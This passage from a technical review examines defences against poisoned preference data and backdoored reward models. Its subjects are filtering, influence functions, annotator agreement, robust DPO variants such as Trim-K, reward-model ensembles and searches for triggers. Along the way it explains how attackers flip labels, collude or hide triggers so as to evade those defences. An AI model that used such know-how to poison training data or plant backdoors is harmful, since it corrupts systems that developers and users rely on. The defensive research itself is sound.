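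They also ran a supervised attack. Gemma wrote 10,000 short answers under instructions to love the target, and the researchers then deleted every answer that openly referred to the target. The remaining answers looked ordinary and terse, but tuning on them still shifted the model's preferences.

The team then applied each filter before training. As a control, they removed 10% of the examples at random. Each cell below gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate. The supervised datasets contained no clean examples, so they have no false positive rate.

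| Filter | Supervised, turkeys | Supervised, UK | RL, turkeys (25% poisoned) | RL, UK, new prompts (25%) | RL, UK, Alpaca prompts (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% / – | 10% / – | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Language model review | 4% / – | 10% / – | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% / – | 6% / – | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic clustering | 16% / – | 7% / – | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

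The three real filters caught between 6% and 68% of the poisoned prompts in the reinforcement learning attacks. Semantic clustering had both the highest rate, against the turkey prompts, and the lowest, against the newly written UK prompts. It would cut the poisoned share of the prompts from 25% to about 10% in the first case, but only to about 24% in the second. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Only 0.1% of Alpaca's examples mention turkeys, while 2.2% mention the United Kingdom, so a batch of turkey prompts stands out more.

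Filtering seemed to help more than these rates suggest. After nearly every filter, the models trained by reinforcement learning chose the target less often than without filtering. But on the two UK attacks, random removal lowered the scores about as much as the real filters did. Random removal leaves the poisoned share roughly unchanged, so it should not have weakened the attack. Draganov and colleagues therefore could not rule out chance variation between training runs as the cause of the drops.

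Language model review caught 7% of the newly written UK prompts, or about nine of 125. The model trained on the remaining data chose the United Kingdom in 14% of comparisons, less often than before any training. Removing nine prompts is unlikely to have caused this, but without the random control, the review would have looked like a successful defence.

The filters beat random removal on the turkey attack but made no clear difference to the supervised attacks. They screened prompts, and the corrupted scores were not in the dataset, so the filters could at best find the prompts that made the hidden reward effective.

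### False alarms on a clean safety dataset

A low false positive rate on one dataset may not carry over to another. Draganov and colleagues set the thresholds for two of the filters using ordinary instructions, then ran the filters on a public collection of harmful prompts for teaching models to refuse. All of the collection was clean, so every flag was a false positive.

| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate, semantic clustering | Actual rate, word frequency |
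|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

At the loosest setting, the word filter would have removed more than three-quarters of a clean safety dataset. Prompts about crime and violence use words that are rare in everyday instructions, so the filter flags them. Using safety data as the reference should help, but the developer would need safety data it already had good reason to trust.

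*The Alignment Illusion* reports error rates for detecting poisoned preference pairs, though the answers in its pairs are images. One detector flagged pairs whose preferred image had an unusually low reward, and another flagged pairs whose preferred image scored too little above the rejected one. With thresholds set to give 5% false positives, they caught 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisoned pairs, respectively. Random flagging would have caught 5%. The attack used correct labels, so the poisoned pairs looked ordinary. The same detectors might do better on flipped labels, where the chosen answer is worse.

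Knowing more about the attack does not always help the defender either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) strengthened the supervised attack and gave the defender unrealistic advantages. One filter had a full description of the method, the target and the model that wrote the answers. In another defence, a language model paraphrased every answer. None of the 11 defences stopped the attack consistently, although the main filters did stop older attacks that used overt content. The attack also worked across models, with text written by Gemma-3 shifting the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The main tests used supervised training and poisoned every answer, so they do not measure how well filters work on preference pairs. The researchers recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the trained model.

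### Error rates when poison is rare

A dataset that is 25% poisoned differs from one in which a single annotator has altered a few hundred labels. Suppose 500 of a developer's 100,000 preference pairs are poisoned. The table applies to this dataset the error rates of semantic clustering on turkeys, the better of the two image detectors, and language model review on the newly written UK prompts.

| True and false positive rates | Poisoned pairs caught | Clean pairs discarded | Poisoned pairs left | Share of flagged pairs that are poisoned |
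|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% and 1% | 340 | 995 | 160 | 25% |
| 8.6% and 5% | 43 | 4,975 | 457 | 0.9% |
| 7% and 3% | 35 | 2,985 | 465 | 1.2% |

Clean pairs outnumber poisoned ones by 199 to 1, so even with a false positive rate of 1%, the best filter wrongly flags nearly three clean pairs for every poisoned pair it catches. At the rates in the last row, the developer loses almost 3,000 clean pairs, and the poisoned share of the dataset falls only from 0.50% to 0.48%. The best filter leaves 160 poisoned pairs. Whether those would be enough for an attack depends on the conditions discussed earlier, such as the starting model and the choice of pairs.

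People could relabel the flagged pairs instead of discarding them. The best filter flags 1,335 pairs, which would take a few days to relabel, and about one in four would be poisoned. A reviewer who kept finding the same odd word next to a wrong label might search the rest of the dataset for it. With the weakest filter, the reviewer would have to read 3,020 pairs to see 35 poisoned ones.

The table is only an illustration, because Draganov and colleagues measured their rates with 25% to 50% of the prompts poisoned, 50 to 100 times the 0.5% assumed here. The difference matters most for word frequency. If every poisoned prompt named the target, poisoning 25% of the prompts would multiply the share about turkeys by about 250, while poisoning 0.5% would multiply it by six. For the United Kingdom, the share would grow by a factor of 12 at 25% but only 1.2 at 0.5%, which could easily pass for normal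 variation.

Other filters might hold up better. An invented trigger word that occurs 500 times and is missing from the reference data would still stand out. Semantic clustering depends on close neighbours, so 500 similar pairs could form a visible cluster even among 100,000. These experiments did not measure either case.

The false positive rates are also imprecise. Semantic clustering flagged almost none of the 375 clean prompts in one UK dataset, but that sample is too small to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. With 99,500 clean pairs, screening would remove about 100 of them at the lower rate and about 500 at the higher.

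### Tracing a reward model's errors to its training pairs

The filters above look for examples that are unusual. Influence functions instead estimate which training pairs make the reward model worse. The developer trains a reward model on the suspect data, then measures its loss on a small validation set of pairs with trusted labels. For each training pair *d*, the method estimates how that loss would change if the pair counted slightly more in training:

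$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

Here θ is the reward model's parameters, ℓ(*d*) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the training pair, and *L*_val is the total loss on the validation set. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, the rate at which a loss changes with each parameter. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises when the parameters move from their trained values. A positive result means that training on the pair increases the validation loss, so the developer should suspect the pair.

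Suppose a reward model has one parameter, a bonus for each extra word. Raising the bonus increases the validation loss at a rate of 2, because the trusted labels favour concise answers, and *H* is 4. A training pair whose label favours the longer answer has a gradient of −1, because a larger bonus would fit it better. Its influence is −2 × ¼ × (−1) = 0.5, which marks it as harmful. A pair whose label favours the shorter answer has a gradient of +1 and an influence of −0.5.

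A real reward model has far too many parameters for this calculation. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 42 million parameters of a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, so *H* would have had nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation instead and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took about 11 hours and the remaining calculation took 92 seconds.

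The test of the method used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with some labels flipped to imitate two biases. In one version, 6.56% of the labels were flipped to favour longer answers. In the other, 4.17% were flipped to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. One trusted set contained 2,629 pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and concise, and the other contained 171 pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and objective.

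The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, against about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. At the same false positive rate, they also caught more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

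The method also found existing labelling errors in the original Anthropic data. People checked the 100 most suspicious pairs and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Of the other 53 suspicious pairs, 38 had correct labels and 15 were ties, so the scores are better suited to choosing pairs for review than to deleting them automatically.

The results depend heavily on the trusted set. As few as 50 pairs were enough to detect the biases, and a small team could carefully label and protect that many. But the AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers took the validation pairs from a different dataset. The developer also has to know roughly what to look for, since a set of concise answers exposes a bias towards length but may reveal little about other problems.

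Results were weaker in a smaller study of ordinary label noise. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 randomly chosen validation pairs. They removed the training pairs with the worst scores and retrained. Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, a 1.5% increase in accuracy. With 1,000 test pairs, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, and the increase was not statistically significant. A method that takes less compute because it leaves out *H* was about as good as random selection at finding the most harmful pairs.

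Neither study tested a backdoor, and influence functions may miss one because the trusted validation pairs would not contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models kept their accuracy on pairs without the trigger, so the poisoned pairs presumably did little to increase the loss on those pairs. The method would need validation pairs that contained the trigger, but a developer who knew the trigger could search the data for it directly.

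Min and colleagues' length test is closer to an attack without a trigger, such as RankPoison, which flipped preference labels to make answers longer. However, RankPoison's flips were carefully chosen, and influence functions have not yet been tested against an adversary who selects pairs to evade them.

*SAFER* (2025) describes another way to find influential annotations. It identifies the preference pairs that matter most for safety with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

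### Agreement between annotators

A developer can also have a second annotator label the same pair without seeing the first label. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, the second annotator would disagree with 27% of honest labels and 73% of flipped ones. In the example with 500 poisoned pairs, relabelling the whole dataset would flag 365 of them, along with 26,865 clean pairs.

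Comparing annotators' labels identifies suspicious annotators more reliably than suspicious pairs. Suppose 40 annotators label 2,500 pairs each and one of them flips 500 labels. That person's expected agreement with colleagues falls from 73% to about 64%. If colleagues relabel 400 of each annotator's pairs, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so a nine-point drop would usually be detectable. Honest annotators also differ in skill and outlook, so low agreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sabotage.

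Disagreements could also expose the trigger. Among prompts containing the secret word, 73% of the labels would conflict with the second opinion, compared with 27% among other prompts. A developer who sorted the disagreements by the words in the prompts might notice this even if the word was too common for a frequency filter to catch.

An attacker who flips only a few labels is much harder to find. An annotator who flipped 25 of 2,500 labels would lower their agreement by less than half a percentage point, and a data supplier who spread 500 flips across all 40 annotators would lower each one's agreement by about a quarter of a point. However, the attacker faces a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments with DPO, flips did the most damage on pairs where a clean model strongly favoured one answer, and a second annotator would probably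 be most likely to object to flips on those same pairs.

Some methods build agreement into the training signal. In a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, Haider, Rahman and colleagues proposed a consensus-based reward to protect against malicious feedback. The product page for *COBRA*, the system that came out of this work, describes a method that separates feedback sources into trusted and suspicious groups, scores each for consistency, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. When feedback becomes unstable, the group whose scores vary less guides the result. According to the page, accuracy under corrupted feedback rose from 48% to 73%, and the largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. These figures are promotional, and the page doesn't give the proportion of feedback that was corrupt.

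The preference for low variance could favour the attacker, because annotators who collude can agree perfectly while honest people disagree about hard cases. COBRA's "trusted anchors" are meant to keep the decision stable, so much of the protection must depend on how the developer chooses them.

Related methods deal with inconsistent labels from honest annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates each annotator's reliability and prioritizes labels with high consensus. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses two reward models, each of which reviews the training pairs the other selects.

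### Separating the prompt writer from the ranker

The system separates prompt writing from labeling by sending each prompt's two answers to a randomly chosen colleague of the person who wrote the prompt. An attacker working alone can then put the trigger word in a prompt but can't add the false label, and the reward model learns from honest labels that the word doesn't affect which answer is better.

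Random assignment would also make the attack much harder for two colluding annotators. If 40 people each wrote 2,500 prompts and ranked their own, two colluders could poison 5,000 pairs. If each prompt went to a random colleague instead, each colluder would receive only about 64 of the other's prompts, so together they could poison about 128 pairs. Because they couldn't know which prompts would reach their partner, they would have to put the trigger in all 5,000. Honest colleagues would label the remaining 4,870 or so, and the data would contain about 38 correctly labeled pairs with the trigger for every poisoned one.

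This arithmetic assumes that the assignment is random and that annotators cannot trade tasks. No experiment has measured how much separation helps, and separation does not prevent some attacks. For example, a dishonest ranker can use an existing feature of the prompts, such as their topic or first word, as the trigger. In public chat interfaces, the person who writes the prompt normally rates the answer too, so the developer would have to send those conversations to someone else for labelling.

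Assigning the prompt and the label to different annotators does not protect against a data supplier or training platform, which can change both after the annotators have finished. To detect such changes, the developer needs a tamper-evident log of what each annotator originally submitted.

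## Training methods that limit the effect of bad labels

Even the best filter in the previous section left about a third of the poisoned examples in the data. Robust training methods change the loss, or the weight of each pair, to limit the effect of the bad labels that remain. The developer can use these methods without knowing which pairs are bad, but has to assume something about how the bad labels arose or how many there are. If that assumption is wrong, the method can do more harm than good.

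### Random errors and deliberate flips

Most robust methods for preference training assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Random errors of this kind pull the model in different directions and partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose which labels to flip so that the errors all pull the model in the same direction.

One method from 2024, which Yang and colleagues call NR-DPO, corrects DPO's loss for a known error rate ε. If *z* is the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and ℓ(*z*) is the usual loss, the corrected loss is

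$$\ell_{\text{NR}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 0.3, the method multiplies each pair's loss by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss the pair would have with its label reversed. If every label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the losses for the wrong labels cancel on average (0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0), leaving exactly the loss for the correct labels.

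The correction also increases the effect of each flipped label on the loss from *z* to *z*/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 times as much here. If the flips are random, the extra weight on honest labels offsets this increase, but if an attacker chooses which labels to flip, the increase helps the attacker.

Another method, DR-DPO, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, since these are more likely to be mislabelled. In the earlier example of the two summaries, the flipped label had about 4.5 times as much effect on the model as the honest one. At the setting Yang and colleagues used, DR-DPO gives the honest label about 4.5 times as much weight as the flipped one, so their effects are about equal. But if the model has already begun to favour the attacker's labels, the honest labels have the higher loss, and DR-DPO gives less weight to those instead.

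Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence between each resulting policy and one trained by ordinary DPO on the correct labels, so zero means no damage. With random flips, NR-DPO reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010, the best result of any method tested. When the flips were chosen to push the policy in the opposite direction from training on the correct labels, NR-DPO did worst, with a divergence of 1.079, compared with 1.066 for DR-DPO and 0.289 for ordinary DPO.

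### How many bad pairs an attacker needs

Theory can give some idea of how large an attack a defence must withstand. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* considers an attacker who adds new pairs to force the learner to adopt a particular target policy. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the training and can write answers with any features the attack requires.

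If the attacker supplies the whole dataset, the number of pairs needed to control DPO is, up to the definition of the tolerance,

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\,(d - t)^2 \right\rceil, \qquad \xi \approx 0.278$$

Here *d* is the distance between the target policy's parameters and the reference model's, *t* is how far the result may be from the target, and λ is the strength of an extra penalty that keeps the parameters near the reference. If λ is 1, *d* is 10 and *t* is negligible, the attacker needs 360 pairs.

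Real attackers usually add to an existing dataset, and the paper's lower bound for DPO is then the same number minus the number of clean pairs. With 10,000 clean pairs, the example gives 360 − 10,000, which is negative, so the bound provides no information. The upper bounds grow roughly in proportion to the clean data, but they show only that a certain number of pairs is enough.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, an earlier paper by Yang, Xu and Lai, describes this result as showing that the number of pairs the attacker needs grows linearly with the size of the dataset. The theorems don't establish this, so it is still an open question whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters.

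The 2025 theory also suggests that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target policy moves further from the reference model. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is informative only if the clean dataset is small or the target is very far away. It therefore doesn't conflict with the experiments in which DPO was slightly easier to poison than PPO.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies attacks that flip labels instead of adding pairs. It assumes a log-linear policy, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed numbers called features, and training adjusts only the weights. Under this assumption, flipping one label changes the gradient by a fixed vector. To make training settle on a target policy, the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors together cancel the original data's gradient at that policy.

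Flipping one label can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so cancelling a gradient of size *G* takes at least *G*/(2β) flips. If *G* is 200 and β is 1, the attacker needs at least 100. According to the paper, a smaller β weakens each flip. But it also weakens the honest labels in the same proportion, so a small β is not necessarily safer. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, lowering β made the poisoned models more harmful.

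The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with *K* flips can succeed. They hold when the individual vectors are short or point in very different directions, so that no *K* of them can add up to what the attack requires. Each guarantee covers only one target policy, and the developer usually doesn't know which policy the attacker is targeting.

Finding the smallest set of label flips is computationally hard in general, but that offers little protection. In a test on 50 real preference pairs, two approximate methods each recovered all seven flips of an attack the researchers had constructed. The policy trained on the flipped data ended up about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target.

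### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

A defender can use the same fixed vectors. Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K Robust-DPO, which removes the *K* pairs whose labels would do the most damage if flipped, without trying to determine whether anyone flipped them.

Let *v* be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. The gradient from an honest label is β(σ(*z*) − 1)*v*, and the gradient from the flipped label is βσ(*z*)*v*. They differ by β*v*, whatever the policy's current weights, so the developer can compute every pair's possible impact before training:

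$$s = \beta\,\lVert v \rVert$$

Suppose each answer has two features and β is 1. A pair whose answers have features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 0.28. A pair whose answers have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a score of 1.41, so flipping its label could shift the gradient five times as much. The method therefore removes pairs whose answers are very different.

An attacker can't change a pair's score in the ranking just by flipping its label, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers leaves the length of *v* unchanged. Editing the prompt or answers, as most of the backdoor attacks described earlier do, can change the score.

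The developer chooses *K* as an upper limit on the number of flips in a dataset of *N* pairs. Let *S* be the sum of the *K* highest scores, which belong to the removed pairs, and let δ be the highest score among the pairs that remain. The theorem states that for any attack with at most *K* flips,

$$\lVert \nabla \tilde F_{\text{trimmed}} - \nabla F_{\text{clean}} \rVert \;\le\; B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}, \qquad B \le \frac{K\delta + S}{N}$$

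The left side is the difference between the developer's gradient, computed on the attacked data after trimming, and the ordinary DPO gradient on the full clean data. *B* is the bias from trimming, which would exist even if no labels had been flipped. The other term is the most that flipped labels in the remaining pairs can contribute to the difference.

A second theorem extends this to the trained policy. If the gradients never differ by more than Δ during training and the loss has curvature of at least μ, the final weights differ by at most Δ/μ. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at most (Δ/μ)²/2.

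These results need several assumptions besides the log-linear policy. Each answer's feature vector must have length at most 1, and training must stay within a limited region around the reference model, where the curvature is positive. Both policies must start from the same weights and use the whole dataset at every step. *K* must also be at least the true number of flips, or the guarantee fails. If *K* is too large, the developer discards more honest data than necessary.

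The log-linear assumption is the most restrictive. When training adjusts all of a language model's weights, the effect of flipping a label changes as the model learns, so a score computed in advance is no longer exact. Yang and colleagues leave guarantees for such models to future work.

### Whether the guarantee beats doing nothing

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the developer sets *K* at 100. The 100 highest scores add up to 15, and the highest remaining score is 0.12. The trimming bias is at most (12 + 15)/10,000, or 0.0027, and the surviving flips can add up to 12/9,900, or about 0.0012. The gradient is therefore off by no more than about 0.0039.

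Without trimming, each flip shifts the average gradient by its score divided by 10,000. If the attacker flipped the 100 pairs with the highest scores and their effects all pointed the same way, the total shift would be 15/10,000, or 0.0015. This worst case is less than half the upper bound that the formula gives for training with trimming.

For any choice of numbers, the worst case without trimming is smaller than the closed-form bound, though not always by this much. The untrimmed worst case is *S*/*N*, and the closed-form bound adds two positive terms to it. Yang and colleagues don't make this comparison or give a bound for untrimmed DPO, but one follows from their result about single flips and the triangle inequality. They do say that their theorem doesn't rank robust methods.

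In the example, trimming could still have the better guarantee if its actual bias is under 0.0003, far below the limit of 0.0027. The bias equals *K*/*N* times the difference between the average gradients of the kept and the removed pairs, so it could be that small if the gradients of the removed pairs pointed in many directions and mostly cancelled out. The developer can't check this exactly, because the bias depends on the correct labels. The limit on the final weights also depends on the curvature, which trimming can raise or lower, so the comparison is certain only for the gradient.

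### What happened in the experiments

Any evidence that trimming helps therefore has to come from the experiments. In these, the policy distributed probability over 100 candidate answers to each prompt, and no language model that writes text was involved. A small, frozen model turned each answer into 384 features, and training adjusted 384 weights.

Besides random flips, the researchers tested two deliberate attacks. The top-impact attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores. The targeted attack flipped labels to push the policy towards the opposite of what honest training would produce. The researchers also tried a penalty that keeps the weights close to the reference model. The table gives the divergence from the clean policy with 30% of labels flipped.

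| Method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| NR-DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked best against the top-impact attack, where it removed every flipped pair and no others. The remaining 0.018 is due to losing 30% of the data. But an attacker has little reason to flip exactly the pairs that the defence deletes.

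Against the targeted attack, trimming alone was worse than no defence. It removed 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs, along with 27,768 unflipped ones. This reduced the flipped share of the data from 30% to 25%, but the unflipped pairs it removed were among those with the strongest influence on training.

Trimming looked much better with the penalty added, but the penalty alone accounted for about 93% of the improvement over ordinary DPO. Trimming reduced the divergence further, from 0.130 to 0.118. This small gain seems to depend on choosing pairs by score, because removing the same number at random, with the same penalty, gave a divergence about 0.009 higher. On clean data or with random flips, however, random removal did slightly better than removal by score.

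WDPO, a method designed for changes in the population whose preferences the data represent, diverged least from the clean policy under the targeted attack, but it diverged almost as much when there was no attack. Methods like this limit the damage from bad labels by limiting how much the policy learns from all labels.

The penalty may have had an unfair advantage in this test, because the reference model seems to have learned from the same pairs with their correct labels. A developer whose data was already poisoned might not have such a model. But the penalty also helped in a smaller test with an untrained reference model, so the reference model's training can't fully explain the benefit.

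That smaller test used 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets and varied the poisoning rate. With 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, trimming with the penalty brought the policy closer to the clean one than ordinary DPO did on all three datasets. With 5% flipped, it left the policy further away, with divergences of 0.024 to 0.039, compared with 0.010 to 0.015 for ordinary DPO. Trimming without the penalty was worse than ordinary DPO in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rate, and tied in the other.

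Most of the attacks described earlier poisoned 5% of the data or less, and the defence helped least at those rates. The comparison isn't exact, because the targeted attack was itself weak at 5%, whereas a backdoor can succeed at that rate. The measure would also be a poor test of a defence against backdoors, because it averages over ordinary prompts, on which a backdoored policy behaves much like a clean one.

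*K* is also hard to choose. In one experiment, the researchers fixed the true share of flips at 20% and chose the *K* that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out pairs. In eight of nine runs of trimming without the penalty, the best choice was to remove nothing. A real developer couldn't choose *K* this way, because it requires a policy trained on correct labels.

A further experiment replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, again with 30% of labels flipped. Trimming alone increased the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297. The penalty alone reduced it to 0.141, adding trimming to the penalty reduced it to 0.115, and also recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106. The pattern matches the main experiment, but results from a network this small are weak evidence about large language models.

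### Combining several reward models

A developer who uses a separate reward model can also train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. An ensemble protects against poisoning only if the attacker can't corrupt most of the models at once, so it offers no such protection when they all learn from the same preference data.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, Rando and Tramèr's 7B and 13B reward models ranked only 28.2% and 28.7% of triggered test pairs correctly. Even if the two models' errors overlapped as little as possible, both must have been wrong on at least 43% of the pairs. Averaging the models would not have corrected those rankings, and a developer checking for disagreement between them would have found none on those pairs.

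Splitting the data among several reward models helps only if the poisoned labels stay together. In the earlier example, 40 annotators labeled 100,000 pairs, and one of them flipped 500 labels. If the developer divides the pairs at random among five reward models, each gets about 100 flipped labels, so its poisoning rate is still about 0.5%. If the developer instead divides them by annotator, eight to a model, one model gets all 500 flipped labels and the other four get none.

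How the developer combines the scores also matters. Only differences between a model's scores are meaningful, so the developer first has to subtract each model's average score for the prompt. Suppose the prompt is the request to wreck a neighbour's car, with the trigger added, and there are two possible answers. After the subtraction, the four clean models give the refusal 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and the poisoned one gives it −4.50. The compliant answer gets the same numbers with the signs reversed.

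| Rule for combining | Refusal | Compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Lowest score | −4.50 | −0.85 |
| Median | 0.75 | −0.75 |

One extreme score can reverse the ranking if the scores are averaged, but the median keeps the correct ranking. Taking the lowest score is a sensible precaution against reward hacking, because the policy can't get a high reward for an answer that only one model overrates. It fails against sabotage, because a single model can push the refusal to the bottom by giving it a low score.

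If an attacker has corrupted no more than two of five models, the median score always lies between the lowest and highest scores from the clean ones. Unlike the Trim-K theorem, this guarantee doesn't require a log-linear policy. But because it depends on the number of corrupted models, three flipped labels in three different groups would void it, even if they did no noticeable harm. Grouping labels by annotator makes the guarantee more useful, because a group stays clean unless one of its own annotators is dishonest.

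However, each reward model learns from only a fifth of the data and will probably be less accurate. With more groups, the method would tolerate more dishonest annotators, but each model would have even less data. The consensus-based reward described earlier uses weighting, which avoids splitting the data but depends on which sources the developer chooses to trust.

Separate annotators are also not enough if the models have something else in common. A data supplier who handles every group's labels can poison all five models, and so can a training platform that swaps labels as it reads them. If the developer builds all five from the same downloaded model, a backdoor in it could carry over to the whole ensemble.

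## Testing the reward model itself

Accuracy on held-out preference pairs can't reveal a backdoor, because the pairs don't contain the trigger. An inspector who has the weights can also score any answer with little compute, calculate how changing any word would affect the score, and read the model's internal activity. A reward model is in some ways easier to examine than a language model, because it returns a single number instead of text.

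### Scoring every one-token answer

One way to test a reward model is to pick a prompt and score every token in the vocabulary as if it were the whole answer. This ranks every possible one-token answer to that prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced the method and applied it to ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

One developer used the same preference data to train two reward models, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

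*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) investigated whether such differences are systematic. The study used 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst, and 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency (such as "success") or communion (such as "friends"). On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The reward models tested are leading public models with no known tampering.

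The bias comes from the language models on which developers build the reward models. To compare two language models directly, the researchers treated the difference between them as a reward, much as DPO does. If a token has probability *p* under Gemma and *q* under Llama, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A word with a probability of 5% under Gemma and 20% under Llama scores 0.17. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a larger log difference, 6.9 instead of 1.4, but its score is practically zero because both probabilities are so small. Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second from last, above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

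Preference training reduces the bias but may not remove it. Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models with identical settings on 77,000 pairs. The gap between the models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

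Scoring tokens this way might also expose a planted preference for a company or a cause, if its name ranked suspiciously high. Nobody seems to have tested this. The method would miss a backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. It also works only for questions with one-word answers.

### Searching for a trigger

To look for a backdoor, the inspector adds candidate strings to the prompts and checks whether the rankings flip. Take *n* preference pairs whose correct ranking is beyond doubt. For a candidate string *t*, the average margin is

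$$D(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i + t,\, y_{c,i}) - r(x_i + t,\, y_{r,i})\big]$$

An irrelevant string should leave *D* positive, and a working trigger should make it clearly negative. Each candidate needs two scorings per pair. The table is based on a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 100 pairs and a machine that does 1,000 scorings a second.

| Trigger length | Candidates | Scorings | Time |
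|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 26 million | 7 hours |
| 2 tokens | 16 billion | 3.3 trillion | 104 years |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 quadrillion | 420 quadrillion | 13 million years |

Trying each candidate on ten pairs first would cut the computation about tenfold. A developer with 1,000 machines could then search all two-token triggers in about four days, but searching all three-token triggers would still be impractical. An invented word often takes several tokens, and an angry tone isn't a fixed string, so an exhaustive search covers only the simplest backdoors.

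Longer triggers require a guided search. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition that tested how well this works. The organisers tuned five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, each with a different trigger and 25% of the data poisoned. For each model, participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, so the targets were language models rather than reward models.

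Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The final score was the sum of the average rewards from the five models, and a lower score meant more harm. It was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The top three teams scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4, while several others scored little better than using no trigger. One participant found one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

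The two best entries relied on comparing the models. Each token has its own embedding in a model, and training on a trigger moves the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far. All five models started from the same base, so the winning team could search each model for the tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in the other four. For four of the models, this narrowed about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates.

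An inspector would have a harder task than the participants, who knew that every model had a backdoor. A month before the deadline, the organisers also revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English. The poisoning rate was 25%, compared with the 5% that Rando and Tramèr had needed, and this probably left larger traces. Rando and colleagues also point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several matching models. The developer could compare the reward model with the language model it started from, but ordinary training changes embeddings too, and training with frozen embeddings would leave no difference in them to find.

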